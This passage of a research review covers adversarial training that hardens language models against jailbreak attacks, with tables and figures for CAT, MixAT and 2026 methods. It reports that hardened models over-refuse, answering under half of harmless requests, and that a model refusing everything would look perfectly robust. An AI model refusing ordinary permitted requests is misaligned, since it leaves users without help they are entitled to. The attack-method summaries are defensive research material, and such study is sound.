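| PGD on embeddings (CAT) | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Paraphrases with PGD (MixAT) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with token search | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

Each kind of discrete training protected the model against the attack used in training but left it vulnerable to the other. CAT gave more even protection, but at least one attack still succeeded on two-thirds of the requests.

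MixAT runs PGD on the embeddings of a paraphrased request in half the batches and uses the original request in the rest. A variant that trained on paraphrases and embedding perturbations separately did somewhat worse. At least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests, and the model answered only 47.2% of harmless requests.

Adding the token search to MixAT's training cut the attack success rate from 15.0% to 7.5%, but training took almost eight times as long, even though only a tenth of the examples used the search. The reduction is only three requests out of 40, so it could be partly chance. Chance is less likely to explain the much larger gap between MixAT and the single-attack methods.

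Adapting the attack to the model during training also matters. Generating all of MixAT's examples in advance against the original model roughly doubled the share of requests that succeeded under at least one attack, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. (The 12.5% and the 15.0% in the table differ by one request.) As with images, the training examples should come from attacks on the current model. But for language models, the range of attacks seems to matter more than the strength of any one of them.

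The main weakness of adversarial training is still that it makes language models less useful. A model that refuses everything would be perfectly robust by these measures, much like Mądry's smallest networks, which gave every image the same label. On the largest model in *MixAT*, with 32 billion parameters, the method reduced the worst-case attack success rate from 100% to 7.5%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. The MMLU score barely changed, from 81.1% to 80.7%. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that tests like MMLU are usually run without chat formatting, so they can miss refusals that a user would encounter.

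### Results from 2026

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) tries to explain why training on perturbed embeddings helps against changes to text. It analyses simplified transformers that lack the usual nonlinear steps and learn linear regression from examples in their input. Fu and Wang proved an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. Their method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty to keep these values similar. They report a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six language models, though the proof doesn't cover models of that kind.

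Another approach leaves the attack alone and changes how much each example counts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average adversarial loss with an expression whose main part is:

τ · log E[exp(L/τ)]

A smaller τ gives more weight to examples with a high loss. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight at τ = 1 but 55% at τ = 10.

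On Mistral-7B, this reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10.0% to about 5.7% for CAT, with a similar amount of compute. For MixAT on Zephyr, the rate fell from 1.25% to zero, a difference of only two successes across 40 requests and four attacks. On Llama 3, a model trained with one version of CAT also reached zero but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. These averages can't be compared with MixAT's worst-case figures.

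Perturbing the embeddings of a fixed set of requests still covers only a small part of what people might ask. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes continuous and latent attacks as a partial answer to this problem. It also describes a newer method, distributional adversarial training, which generates new harmful requests, then searches for perturbations around each one. Like MixAT, this method runs a local search such as PGD only after another process has supplied varied starting points.
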